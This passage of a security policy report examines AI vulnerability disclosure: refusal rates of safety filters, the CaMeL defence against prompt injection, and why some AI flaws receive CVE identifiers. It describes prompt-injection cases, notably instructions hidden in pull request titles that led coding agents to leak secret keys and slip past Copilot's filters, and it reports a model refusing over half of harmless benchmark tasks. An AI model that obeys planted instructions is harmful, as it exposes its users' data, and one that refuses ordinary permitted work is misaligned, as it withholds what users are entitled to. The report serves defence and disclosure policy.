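| Cheap filter, then a larger one for suspicious cases | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger filter for suspicious cases | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Testers found one serious weakness in the final system, a lower rate than in the other three. It is therefore more robust than the older filters, and it also costs less and refuses fewer requests. If the older filters in this comparison cost about as much as the 2025 ones, the final system adds less than 1% to the cost of running the model.

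Cunningham and colleagues compare their system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported in 2025, which probably overstates the improvement. Their own version of the older system refused 0.073% of requests, and the new rate is about a third lower than that. They ran the final system on a month of real traffic without letting it block anything, but they don't report how many of the flagged requests were legitimate.

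An average refusal rate also doesn't show which users are refused. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other filters did. Suppose 1% of requests concern chemistry or biology, and all the refusals are for those requests. An overall refusal rate of 0.05% would then mean that 5% of chemistry and biology requests were refused, and chemists and biologists could fairly complain that the assistant had become less useful.

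These results are also limited to weapons, a subject a developer can describe in a list of topics. Prompt injection can't be described that way. "Forward this invoice to the accountant" is an ordinary request if the user wrote it and an attack if a stranger hid it in a document, so a filter that checks only the text can't distinguish the two.

Developers can also train the model itself to refuse, but then they have no separate threshold to adjust if it refuses too much. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which AI agents handle e-mail, payments and travel bookings while attackers try to plant instructions. Even with no attack present, Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks on safety grounds. The count presumably includes any task that it refused in at least one of several set-ups, since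 it completed 69% of the tasks in the simplest set-up.

Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect that Fable 5 associated the benchmark with attacks and responded more cautiously. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how often customers encounter refusals, but it shows that a refusal rate measured on one kind of work may not hold for another.

### Agents that plan before they read

Filters and training are meant to make a model resist hostile text. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, assumes that some hostile text will succeed and limits what it can do. It divides an agent's work between two language models. The privileged model receives the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. Separate software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and can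 check a security policy before every action.

In the opening example, a user asks for a summary of a stranger's document. The privileged model's program would fetch the document, have the quarantined model summarize it, and show the result. Hidden instructions can distort the summary, but they can't make the agent e-mail the user's data, because the program has no step that sends e-mail. Because CaMeL doesn't prevent such distortion, it would probably not have prevented FireTail's attack on Gemini, whose only effect was a false answer about a meeting.

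According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), the original results on AgentDojo showed nearly all attacks stopped and comparable performance on the user's tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom also worked on CaMeL, found larger losses when they divided the same tasks among several agents under a coordinator. They tested each model on 97 harmless tasks and 949 cases with a planted attack.

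| Model | Harmless tasks completed without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent | With multi-CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
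| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

Multi-CaMeL, their extended version, sends instructions and untrusted data through separate channels, and no attack succeeded against it. It addresses a weakness that appears when agents pass text to one another. One agent may correctly treat a web page as untrusted, but if the coordinator copies the page's text into its instructions to a second agent, the second agent obeys that text. Tenable's attack on ChatGPT exploited the same kind of misplaced trust.

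The older models gained the most security and lost the most usefulness. With multi-CaMeL, the share of attacks that succeeded against GPT-4.1 fell from more than a third to zero, but its task completion rate fell from more than three-quarters to about a quarter. GPT-5.5's completion rate fell by about 21 points with no measurable gain in security, because none of the benchmark's attacks had worked on it before.

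Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating the GPT-5.5 result as a reason not to adopt such a design, though a vendor could cite it as one. The benchmark's attacks are fixed in advance, while a real attacker can adapt to the model. In large tests, adaptive attackers have succeeded at least sometimes against every leading model tested. CaMeL's advantage is that its protection doesn't depend on the model recognizing the attack. A customer who adopts it loses a known share of tasks in exchange for protection against an unknown number of attacks.

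Most of the failures occurred because the privileged model must write its program before it sees any data, so it can't add a step when an e-mail or search result shows that one is needed. An ordinary agent can add the step, and this flexibility makes it useful. But the same flexibility lets a stranger's text redirect the agent, so the trade-off is more than an engineering defect.

The loss in usefulness still varies with the model and the work. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, GPT-5.5 completed 87.5% of tasks without CaMeL and 79.5% with multi-CaMeL. The losses in both benchmarks tended to be smaller for stronger models, which are better at anticipating what a program will need. But the tests left out CaMeL's optional security policies, such as a ban on sending private data to unauthorized people, and adding them might lower the completion rates further. The software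 that tracks data also misses some indirect influences, so the protection is not yet complete.

Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to confine, because they normally decide what to click after seeing each new page. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design to them. With the larger commercial models, the confined agents kept at most 57% of their performance. A hostile page could still steer an agent toward whichever of its planned steps the attacker preferred.

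Simpler restrictions also make a model less useful. The Record reported that one proposal David C cites would, by its author's admission, "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". The proposal is presumably the rule that limits a model to the privileges of whoever wrote the text it reads. Under that rule, an assistant that had just read a customer's complaint could not look up the customer's order without help from ordinary software or a person.

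### When the repair is to retrain

Fixing a learned flaw in the model itself can cost more than the training run, because the developer has to test the new model on far more than the reported attack. Those tests may show that something else has stopped working.

In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025), researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, to follow its developer's instructions more faithfully, then tested it on AgentDojo's easiest tasks with attacks present. Training on good examples reduced successful attacks from 4.2% to 0.9% and raised completed tasks from 24.9% to 31.8%. A further round, training the model to prefer better answers over worse ones, stopped the remaining attacks but reduced completed tasks to 28.2%.

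The margins of error for completed tasks overlap, so neither the rise nor the fall is certain. A model that completes so few tasks may also fail to carry out an attacker's instructions only because it isn't capable enough. Still, the first round gives no sign that making a model more robust must make it less useful. The second round suggests why a vendor might stop before removing every known attack.

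In the early 2020s, CSET warned about partial patches that make models less useful, and it expected users to have to do more to protect themselves. Bunzel's figures suggest that the warning still holds for image classifiers. Anthropic's newer filters are also incomplete, but they are an exception to the warning about usefulness.

CSET also found that attacks on machine learning were brittle, often failed, and mattered more as warnings than as practical threats. That finding has held up less well. Attacks on today's assistants can work through a calendar invitation or a comment on a web page, and the assistant may have access to the victim's mail. A vendor can no longer assume that only academics will be interested in a flaw it leaves unfixed.

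### What the trade-off justifies

A vendor can fairly stop at an incomplete fix if a complete one would remove too much of what customers use the product for. There may also be no complete fix, and David C thinks this may always be the case for prompt injection. He advises organizations to treat it as a risk that remains after all their precautions. He also advises them to record what the model reads and does, and to investigate failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several tries. He tells buyers to distrust any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

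David C still thinks vendors should act. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after developers had built databases into many websites with little protection, and it took a decade of breaches to bring better defaults. He fears that prompt injection will follow the same course.

A vendor that leaves a flaw in place because fixing it would make the model less useful should therefore be able to name the repair it rejected and estimate how much usefulness would be lost. Customers can judge a reason such as "GPT-5.5 would complete 66 tasks out of 100 instead of 87." The same vendor would have a poor excuse for leaving hidden characters in a calendar invitation, since removing them has so little effect on usefulness.

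Customers will also differ in how much usefulness they would give up for security. A hospital might accept losing a fifth of its assistant's abilities to keep patients' records safe, while a marketing agency might refuse. Users therefore have a greater need to know about a flaw when it is harder to fix without harming the product. The vendor could offer both a strict mode and a flexible one, but only customers who know about the flaw can choose sensibly between them.

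A vendor that has decided not to fix a flaw no longer needs time to prepare a fix, so it needs some other reason to keep the flaw secret. It may still have good reason to withhold a working attack, but it can describe the flaw without publishing the prompt that exploits it.

The trade-off is an even weaker reason to refuse a CVE identifier. Publishing a record doesn't change the model, so it can't lower the model's accuracy or make it refuse legitimate requests. The CVE rules also don't require a fix before publication. A vendor may have other grounds for refusing, such as that the behavior breaks no security policy, but it has to argue those separately from any loss of usefulness a fix would cause.

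## Why similar flaws are numbered in one product and not in another

Vendors assign CVE identifiers to some AI flaws, including prompt injections. In 2025 Microsoft assigned one to a data leak in its Copilot assistant, and in 2026 Amazon assigned one to a flaw in a toolkit for building AI agents. But when the security researcher Aonan Guan showed that strangers could steal secret keys through coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub, all three companies paid a bounty and none assigned an identifier.

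| Product | What an attacker could do | Identifier | Did users have to act? | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak) | Obtain a customer's information | CVE-2025-32711, from Microsoft | No | June 11, 2025 |
| Salesforce's Anypoint Code Builder | Inject code | CVE-2025-10875, from Salesforce | Yes, by updating | November 4, 2025 |
| 1millionbot's Millie chatbot | Get forbidden answers and use the company's paid resources | CVE-2026-4399, from INCIBE | Unclear | March 31, 2026 |
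| Amazon's Strands Agents Tools | Run code on the agent's computer | CVE-2026-78379, from Amazon | Yes, by updating | August 25, 2026 |
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | Steal a project's keys | None | Yes, if they had stayed on an old version | Public on April 15, 2026 |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | Steal a project's Gemini key | None for this flaw | Yes, if they had stayed on an old version | Public on April 15, 2026 |
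| GitHub's Copilot Agent | Steal access tokens | None | They had nothing to install | Public on April 15, 2026 |

### Three vendors that numbered their own flaws

The EchoLeak flaw let a stranger extract information from Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions using a company's own e-mail and documents. According to Microsoft's severity assessment in GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), a copy of the official record, the attacker needed no account and the victim did not have to do anything. Because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, Microsoft tagged the record "exclusively-hosted-service" and put a dash in place of a version number. Microsoft did not describe the repair, so readers can't tell whether the company changed the model or the software around it.

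Salesforce assigned four identifiers on one day, two for each of two programming tools. In each tool, a prompt injection could either inject code or alter configuration files. In Anypoint Code Builder, version 1.11.6 fixed the code injection and version 1.12.1 fixed the problem with configuration files, so the two flaws were independently fixable in the CVE Program's sense. The record for the second flaw contains an error. In GCVE's copy, one field lists every version before 1.12.1 as affected, but the field that uses standard product names lists only versions before 1.11.6. A scanner that relies on the standard names would report version 1.11.6 as unaffected.

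Amazon's flaw was in Strands Agents Tools, a package that developers install to give AI agents abilities such as running Python programs. The agent was supposed to get a person's consent before it ran any code. According to GCVE's copy of the record, a crafted prompt could bypass the consent check by passing a setting through another tool. Amazon classified this as a prompt injection, but the check that failed was ordinary code. Amazon fixed the flaw in version 0.8.5 and told users to upgrade.

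### The Millie record and rule 4.1.6

INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gave an identifier to a flaw in 1millionbot's chatbot Millie. A user could phrase questions so that the chatbot returned forbidden information or did tasks outside its purpose. GCVE's copy of the record attributes this to the user evading "containment mechanisms implemented during LLM model training". INCIBE calls the attack a prompt injection, but it is a jailbreak in this report's terms because the user is the attacker.

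This is hard to reconcile with rule 4.1.6, which says that CNAs should not count the bypass of an inherently imperfect protection as a vulnerability. That rule was already in force, in version 4.1.0 of the CVE Program's rules, when INCIBE published the record. INCIBE could have justified an exception with a figure showing that Millie's restrictions were fundamentally ineffective, or with a promise by 1millionbot to detect such attacks, but it mentions neither.

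The best argument for INCIBE's decision to assign a CVE is that the jailbreak could allow unauthorized use of a service. According to the record, an attacker could run unrelated tasks using 1millionbot's resources or its access to OpenAI's models, which 1millionbot presumably pays for. But a chatbot on a public website will answer anyone, and an attacker who only wants to run up the bill could do so with permitted questions. The jailbreak makes the service more useful to the attacker but doesn't give access to anything that was closed before.

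The severity score doesn't reflect this defense. INCIBE rated the flaw 8.7 out of 10 for a high loss of confidentiality, with no harm to integrity or availability. That rating would make sense if the "prohibited information" included other people's data or company secrets, but the description doesn't mention either. INCIBE may have known more than it published, or it may have followed the rule that favors assignment in unclear cases. Rule 4.1.6 is only a recommendation, so INCIBE didn't violate a requirement.

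The record also lists version 3.6.0 as both the affected version and the fixed version, so an organization that uses Millie can't tell from the record whether its software is still vulnerable.

### Three coding agents without identifiers

GitHub is a website where programmers store code and work on it together. Projects there can use GitHub's automation service, GitHub Actions, to start an AI agent whenever somebody proposes a code change (a pull request) or reports a problem (an issue). The agent reads what the person wrote and often runs in the environment that holds the project's secret keys.

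*Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026) describes how a stranger can exploit this arrangement. Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, which checks pull requests for security problems, put the title of a pull request straight into Claude's prompt. Guan put instructions in a title, and Claude ran commands that revealed the project's keys and posted the result as a comment. He and researchers from Johns Hopkins University then got Google's Gemini CLI Action to publish its own Gemini key in a comment on an issue.

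Guan got past three additional protections in GitHub's Copilot Agent, which filtered secrets out of the agent's commands, scanned its output for keys and limited its network connections. A project member had to assign the issue containing his instructions to Copilot, but Guan hid them where a person reading the page would not see them, so the member had no reason to be suspicious.

Anthropic received Guan's report in October 2025 and paid him $100 in November. It rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10, blocked the command he had used, and updated its documentation to warn that the tool was "not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and should review only trusted pull requests. Guan points out that an attacker could get the same information without the blocked command. Google paid him $1,337. GitHub first closed the report as a known issue that it could not reproduce, then reopened it when Guan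 supplied more evidence, and paid him $500 in March 2026. GitHub called the flaw a "previously identified architectural limitation" and said it was looking for ways to further restrict the exposure.

Lyons reported in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (April 2026) that none of the three vendors had assigned an identifier or published an advisory, and none answered her questions. Guan told her that he knew of users who had pinned their projects to a vulnerable version and might never find out that it was vulnerable.

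Anthropic has a partial defense under the CVE rules, under which CNAs should not count well-documented changes to default settings as vulnerabilities. By default, GitHub withholds a project's secrets from pull requests made from outside copies of the project, so the attack requires a project that has changed this setting or accepts pull requests from less trusted members. However, Anthropic revised its warning only after Guan's report, and its own score of 9.4 makes it hard to argue that the flaw had no real security impact. GitHub came closer to accepting a risk, since it agreed that the exposure was real but left some of it in place.

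Google has since assigned an identifier to a different flaw in the same product. Deeba's *Google Fixes CVSS 10 Gemini CLI Vulnerability Enabling GitHub Issue-Based RCE* describes an attack that the firm Pillar Security demonstrated on April 20, 2026. Google released an advisory and patches by April 24, and the identifier, CVE-2026-12537, followed two months later. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-37208* (2026), which reproduces the advisory, Gemini CLI had automatically trusted a project's folder when it ran unattended. The CVE Program's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026) describes a malicious configuration file that runs code on the host computer, and it credits neither Guan nor his colleagues. The patches also limited which commands the agent could run, which may hinder Guan's attack too, but the CVE record does not mention his finding.

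### How many prompt injections have identifiers

One way to count CVE Records for prompt injection is to take those that cite its catalog entry, CWE-1427. The table below covers 17 of the 19 such records, by year of publication.

| Assigner | 2025 | 2026, to October 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Salesforce | 4 | 0 |
| GitLab | 1 | 1 |
| Tenable | 1 | 0 |
| Eclipse Foundation | 0 | 2 |
| GitHub | 0 | 2 |
| VulnCheck | 0 | 2 |
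| Amazon | 0 | 1 |
| HCL | 0 | 1 |
| INCIBE | 0 | 1 |
| Microsoft | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **6** | **11** |

These numbers are tiny compared with the tens of thousands of CVE Records published each year. They also exclude some of the most serious cases, because each CNA chooses how to classify a flaw. EchoLeak is absent because Microsoft classified it under CWE-74, a general entry for injection attacks. An older copy, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists it under CWE-77, command injection, so a flaw's classification can change. Microsoft also used CWE-77 for two other information leaks in hosted versions of Copilot, recorded in the CVE Program's *CVE-2025-59272* and in GCVE's copy of CVE-2025-59252. Google classified its Gemini CLI flaw as CWE-20, improper input validation.

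The count also includes at least one flaw that hardly depends on a language model. MCP Calculate Server, a small program that does arithmetic for AI agents, ran mathematical expressions as program code. The flaw's record cites CWE-1427 alongside the ordinary entry for code injection, and the flaw was fixed in the calculator.

CNAs also divide flaws differently. Salesforce assigned four identifiers according to what the attacker could do. The Eclipse Foundation assigned two to its programming tool Theia according to where the hostile text came from, one for file and folder names and one for prompt templates stored in a project. Both flaws could lead to the same leaks. If Salesforce had counted only by the source of the text, it might have needed just two identifiers.

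The apparent rise from 2025 to 2026 is therefore weak evidence that prompt injections have become more common, or that vendors have become more willing to number them. Part of the rise may come from relabeling. Microsoft, for example, used older CWE entries for Copilot in 2025, then used CWE-1427 for a flaw in Edge for iPhones in August 2026. Counts of CVE Records also cannot include Guan's three findings.

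### Installed software and hosted services

A natural explanation is that customers need an identifier when they have to install an update, but not when the vendor repairs a service on its own servers. A case from Tenable fits this well. A flaw in ChatGPT's website let a link submit a prompt as soon as somebody clicked it. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025) rates the flaw as high severity and gives no CVE identifier. Users never had to install anything. OpenAI rolled out a repair to 1% of users in April 2025 and then to everyone, Tenable found in May that the problem persisted, and OpenAI announced better protection in July, the month Tenable was ready to publish the flaw.

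Three months later, Tenable itself assigned CVE-2025-36730 to a flaw in Windsurf, a programming tool that people install. Text in a file's name could act as instructions to Windsurf's AI model. Tenable scored the flaw only 4.6, so severity doesn't explain why it got an identifier and the ChatGPT flaw did not.

A flaw in a hosted service can still get a CVE identifier, as EchoLeak did. Microsoft appears to have followed its policy, in place since 2024, of numbering critical flaws even in its cloud services. In installed products, it also numbers less serious flaws, such as the one in Edge, which it scored 5.4.

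A policy based on severity gives the vendor a good deal of influence, because the vendor usually provides the score. Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3, which CVSS classes as critical, while NIST scored it 7.5, which is only high. Microsoft counted some harm to integrity and harm that spread beyond Copilot, and NIST counted neither. If Microsoft's cutoff follows the CVSS classes, NIST's score would have put EchoLeak below it.

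The CVE rules allow such policies because each CNA decides what counts as significant harm. Two vendors of hosted assistants can therefore follow the same rule and reach opposite decisions on similar leaks. The Amazon and Google identifiers discussed here are for software that customers install, so they do not show how either company treats its hosted AI services.

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, runs the Copilot Agent on its own servers, which could explain why Guan's finding has no identifier there. GitHub also first said the finding posed no significant security risk, which would explain the missing identifier if GitHub uses a severity cutoff like Microsoft's. Hosting can't explain the other two cases, because projects can keep using old versions of Anthropic's and Google's tools after a fix is released.

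### Whether the vendor has a discrete repair

A vendor can assign an identifier more easily when it can point to one faulty part and one version that repairs it. Of the 17 records, 10 list a repaired version without internal contradictions. Their descriptions mostly concern software around the model, such as Amazon's consent check or Theia's automatic loading of prompt templates. Tenable's record mentions SWE-1, the model Windsurf was using, but lists Windsurf as the affected product. None of the 17 lists a weights file. CNAs have therefore mostly numbered prompt injections the way NVIDIA recommends.

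A flaw can get an identifier without a fix, however. In October 2026, VulnCheck, a security company that is also a CNA, assigned one to a flaw in MoviePilot, a program whose AI assistant could run commands planted on web pages. The record covers every version up to 3.1.5 and lists no fixed version.

A repair also doesn't guarantee an identifier. In May 2026 Lyons reported in *Even Claude agrees* (2026) that Anthropic had fixed two flaws in the network sandbox of Claude Code, its programming agent, without an identifier or public disclosure. According to Guan, who found both, one of them let an attacker send anything inside the sandbox, including credentials and source code, to any server on the internet. A hole in a sandbox is a conventional software flaw with a discrete repair, and people can recognize it as one without deciding what a model should refuse.

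This weakens the explanation in The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* that vendors stayed silent because no established framework exists for disclosing flaws in AI agents. It is unclear how to disclose a model's general tendency to obey strangers, but that uncertainty can't explain the silence about the sandbox. Vendors had also been numbering prompt injections for over a year when Guan published. In February 2025, for instance, GitLab assigned CVE-2024-3303 to a leak of private issues.

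### Harm to other people

Vendors' policies treat a jailbreak in the user's own session as less serious than an attack on someone else, and the records mostly reflect this. Only one of the 17 records, Millie's, describes a user getting around a chatbot's restrictions. In GitLab's newest case, from October 2026, one user could insert text into an AI agent's instructions and make it run commands that appeared to come from other users.

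But harm to others was at least as clear in Guan's cases. The victims were the projects whose keys he could take, and an attacker could use those keys to run up charges or change code. If identifiers depended on how much a flaw harmed others, his findings would have them and Millie probably would not. Harm to others is good evidence that a flaw qualifies under the CVE definition, but a vendor may still not act on it.

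### Who had the right to assign

The organization responsible for the product assigned the identifier in 11 of the 17 records. The CVE Program gives that organization the first opportunity to decide whether to assign one. *Expected Impact of the CNA Rules 4.0*, an episode of the program's podcast We Speak CVE, describes this "right of refusal" as fundamental to the rules. Other CNAs respect this right. VulDB, a vulnerability database that also assigns identifiers, tells finders in *CVE Numbering Authority* to contact the CNA with the matching scope first and to include any reply they have already received.

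Other organizations issued the remaining six identifiers: INCIBE for Millie, Tenable for Windsurf, and VulnCheck for MoviePilot and Context7, a service that supplies coding agents with documentation. The makers of these products presumably had no CNA of their own. In such cases an outside organization decides, and it has less reason to play down the flaw. It may also have some reason to number it, since security companies gain credit from their findings. This may be why a small company's chatbot has an identifier for a jailbreak while far better-known chatbots do not.

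Two cases involving GitHub show that the right to assign a CVE is separate from the nature of the flaw. nnU-Net, an open-source project for analyzing medical images, used another of Anthropic's GitHub tools to sort incoming issues. As in Guan's attacks, the text of an issue went directly into Claude's prompt, and any GitHub user could submit one. An attacker could influence the agent's comments and labels, which is less serious than stealing keys. On May 12, 2026, four weeks after Guan published his findings, GitHub assigned CVE-2026-44246 to nnU-Net. GitHub was acting as a CNA for open-source projects, most likely at the request of nnU-Net's maintainers.

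GitHub thus gave an identifier to a milder flaw of the same kind in someone else's project, nnU-Net, while its own Copilot Agent had none when Lyons reported on it. The nnU-Net maintainers treated the danger as a fault in how they had set up the agent, fixed it in version 2.4.1 and published an advisory, whereas GitHub treated the danger in Copilot as a limitation of the design. Both descriptions are defensible, and in each case whoever chose the description also had the first say over the identifier.

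A vendor's choice is not always final. Noma Security published its findings on Context7 on March 5, 2026. Upstash, which makes Context7, responded in a LinkedIn post, and VulnCheck assigned an identifier on August 18, more than five months after the flaw became public. A Root can also overrule a vendor's refusal to number a public flaw. Guan's findings have been public since April, but neither he nor Lyons mentions a request to another CNA or a Root. If nobody made one, the identifiers are missing because of the vendors' decisions, and nobody independent has ruled on whether the flaws qualify.

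## Whether an identifier would help the people who use the system

If a Root overruled Anthropic and had a CVE identifier assigned to Guan's finding, projects still running an old version of Claude Code Security Review could learn of the flaw from an ordinary scanner. The tool has numbered releases, so the CVE record could list the vulnerable ones. An identifier for a flaw in a model's weights would be harder to use. A security team would have to find out whether the customer has the model, decide how urgent the flaw is, and often deal with it without a patch.

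### Finding the model

Spring and colleagues doubted that scanners could detect machine-learning flaws the way they detect an outdated web server, because products rarely reveal which model they contain and companies often leave models out of their inventories. They expected that staff would have to add models mostly by hand, at least in the medium term. If a model wasn't in the inventory, its CVE identifier could make no practical difference, because no scan would match it to a running system.

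If a hospital runs an assistant that answers patients' e-mails on its own computers, a scanner can recognize an exact copy of a vulnerable weights file by its hash, even if somebody has renamed the file. But changing a single parameter changes the hash. If the supplier trained the model further on medical letters, or stored its parameters less precisely to save memory, the hash will no longer match, although the flaw may remain.

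The scanner then needs a record of which model the supplier started from. Suppliers can state this in a software bill of materials, a list of the components in a product, and common formats for such lists can describe models as well as code. Spring and colleagues note that companies already struggle to track ordinary software libraries, so models would add to an existing problem. Even a complete list shows only which earlier models a model was built from. Further training may have weakened the flaw or made it worse, so a match is a reason to test the model but doesn't prove that it is vulnerable.

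With a hosted assistant, the hospital has no file to scan, and the vendor can replace the model overnight without changing the product's name. The hospital can ask the vendor which model is running, or try the attack itself. If the attack works 10% of the time, a tester needs 29 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. Even if all 29 fail, the vendor may have blocked only that wording.

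A record for a hosted service can be useful even without a version number. Microsoft's record for EchoLeak has none, but a customer that knew it had used Copilot before the fix could check whether anyone had taken its data.

NIST decided in April 2026 to no longer add product lists to every record, which makes scanning less reliable for all kinds of flaws. A scanner that depends on those lists could miss a model flaw outside NIST's priority groups unless the CNA supplied usable product names.

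### What a team can do without a patch

Suppose the hospital learns that a hostile e-mail can make its assistant reveal other patients' records, and the vendor has no fix. The hospital could let the assistant read only messages from registered patients. This would reduce the number of possible attackers, but a patient, or somebody who has broken into a patient's account, could still send a hostile e-mail.

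Removing tools and permissions would protect the hospital better. If the assistant can open only the record of the patient who wrote the message, it can't reveal anyone else's, even if the model still follows hostile instructions. The hospital would lose some functions, such as finding a relative's appointment.

It could also have staff approve every reply. At 30 seconds each, 400 replies a day would take three hours and 20 minutes to review, which may be much of the time the assistant saves. Reviewers who see hundreds of harmless replies may also stop reading them closely.

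The last option is to stop using the assistant. According to GovCIO Media's *CISA Tells Agencies to Remove These Vulnerable Edge Devices*, a February 2026 CISA directive similarly requires federal agencies to phase out network edge devices that no longer receive security updates, with deadlines over 24 months to list and remove them. An agency can replace an old router with a supported one, but a hospital that changes language models will probably get another that is open to prompt injection.

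The hospital could take any of these measures after reading general advice about prompt injection. A CVE Record is more useful if it describes the conditions for the attack. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* recommends that participating companies record the relevant configurations, login requirements and other dependencies, and suggest controls for customers who can't update immediately. The pilot is mainly about flaws that AI tools find in software, but the same details would help with a model flaw. If the hospital knew that the leak required access to several patients' records, it would know which permission to remove.

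### How one flaw can score 10.0 or 5.3

Many security teams use the CVSS severity score to decide what to deal with first, although the base score is not meant to set priorities on its own. Spring and colleagues tried scoring VU#425163, CERT/CC's note on gradient descent, with CVSS 3.1. They assumed that an attacker could act over a network, with low complexity, no account and no action by a user. CVSS assigns a number to each answer and multiplies them to give an exploitability value:

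8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89

For the impact, they considered the attack that made a Tesla change lanes. The harm there spreads beyond the model, which CVSS calls a changed scope. They rated the loss of integrity as high because the model gives wrong answers, and the loss of availability as high because the car could crash. They assumed no loss of confidentiality. CVSS counts a high loss as 0.56, a low loss as 0.22 and no loss as 0, and combines them as follows:

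1 − (1 − 0) × (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.56) = 0.8064

For a changed scope, the impact value is

7.52 × (0.8064 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.8064 − 0.02)¹⁵ ≈ 5.76

The score is 1.08 times the sum of impact and exploitability, or about 10.4, which CVSS caps at 10.0.

Now suppose a website uses a network trained in the same way to sort holiday photographs. A stranger can upload an altered picture as easily as before, so exploitability is still 3.89. But a wrong label affects only the sorting, so the scope is unchanged and the loss of integrity is low. The impact is 6.42 × 0.22, or about 1.41, and the score is 5.3.

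The 4.7-point difference comes entirely from what people use the network for. CVSS asks analysts to assume a "reasonable worst case", which is hard to identify for an algorithm or a general-purpose model with thousands of uses. Spring and colleagues expected most flaws in trained models to score above 9.0, which CVSS classes as critical. Those scores would do little to help a security team decide which model to deal with first.

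The same formula produces both of EchoLeak's scores, and exploitability is 3.89 in each. NIST counted only a high loss of confidentiality, which gives 7.5. Microsoft also counted a low loss of integrity and a changed scope, which gives 9.3.

CVSS lets customers recalculate a score for their own circumstances. A shop that uses a person detector to count visitors could lower the score of a flaw in it, while a warehouse that uses the same detector for security could leave the score high. This works only if somebody at each organization does the calculation and knows what the model controls.

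OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, has proposed a scoring system for AI that combines a CVSS score with a rating of an agent's features, such as its autonomy and its access to tools. This would distinguish a simple chatbot from an assistant that can send e-mail, but it would not by itself distinguish a hospital from a marketing agency that uses the same assistant with the same tools.

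Spring and colleagues preferred Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which leads to a decision, such as waiting or acting immediately, instead of a number. To reach it, an organization answers questions such as whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, whether an attacker can automate the attack, and how much harm it would do to people or to the organization's work. The shop and the warehouse could give the same answers about the attack and still reach different decisions because the harm would differ. A model's publisher can't answer the question about harm for every customer, so SSVC leaves more of the assessment to the organizations that can.

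Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to “patch smarter”* (2026) describes two other measures. EPSS estimates the chance that somebody will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days, and NIST's proposed LEV estimates the chance that somebody already has. Both could be misleading for prompt injection. A hostile instruction can look like any other sentence in an e-mail, so a low estimate may mean only that nobody noticed the attacks.

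### Federal deadlines and contracts

On June 10, 2026, CISA issued a directive that changed how US federal civilian agencies decide which vulnerabilities to fix first. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* describes the change as replacing the severity score with risk. According to CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), the deadline for fixing a vulnerability depends on four questions. CISA publishes the answers to three of them for every CVE identifier, and each agency answers the fourth, about exposure.

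| Question | Why a model flaw may be hard to fit |
|---|---|
| Is the vulnerable system publicly exposed? | An internal assistant can read a stranger's e-mail even if outsiders can't connect to it |
| Is the flaw in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog? | The directive identifies these flaws by their CVE identifiers |
| Can an attacker automate every step? | An attack may fail on most attempts, but a program can keep trying |
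| Would the attacker gain partial or total control of the system? | A wrong answer can do serious harm without giving the attacker control of a computer |

The directive could therefore give low priority to a model flaw that does a lot of damage. An attacker who fools a camera at a guarded entrance may control only one of its outputs, but that output lets an intruder in.

Deadlines range from three to 60 days, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, and agencies can leave some low-risk flaws until the next major upgrade. An agency has three days to fix a flaw that is in the KEV catalog, affects a publicly exposed system, and lets an attacker automate the attack and take total control. In these cases, it must also check whether somebody has already broken in.

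Agencies must begin following these timelines by December 7, 2026, but CISA was already setting short deadlines before then. On Tuesday, October 27, DiMolfetta (2026) reported one for flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*.

A model flaw without a CVE identifier can't meet the KEV condition for the three-day deadline, even if attackers are using it. In its August guidance, CISA still tells agencies to repair flaws that the numbering rules exclude, but an identifier makes that duty easier to track and enforce.

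The directive doesn't directly bind private companies, but it tells agencies to review their contracts with suppliers that run federal systems. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), expects agencies to add the requirements to those contracts. The firm also warns that people may mistake the federal deadlines for a schedule every organization should follow.

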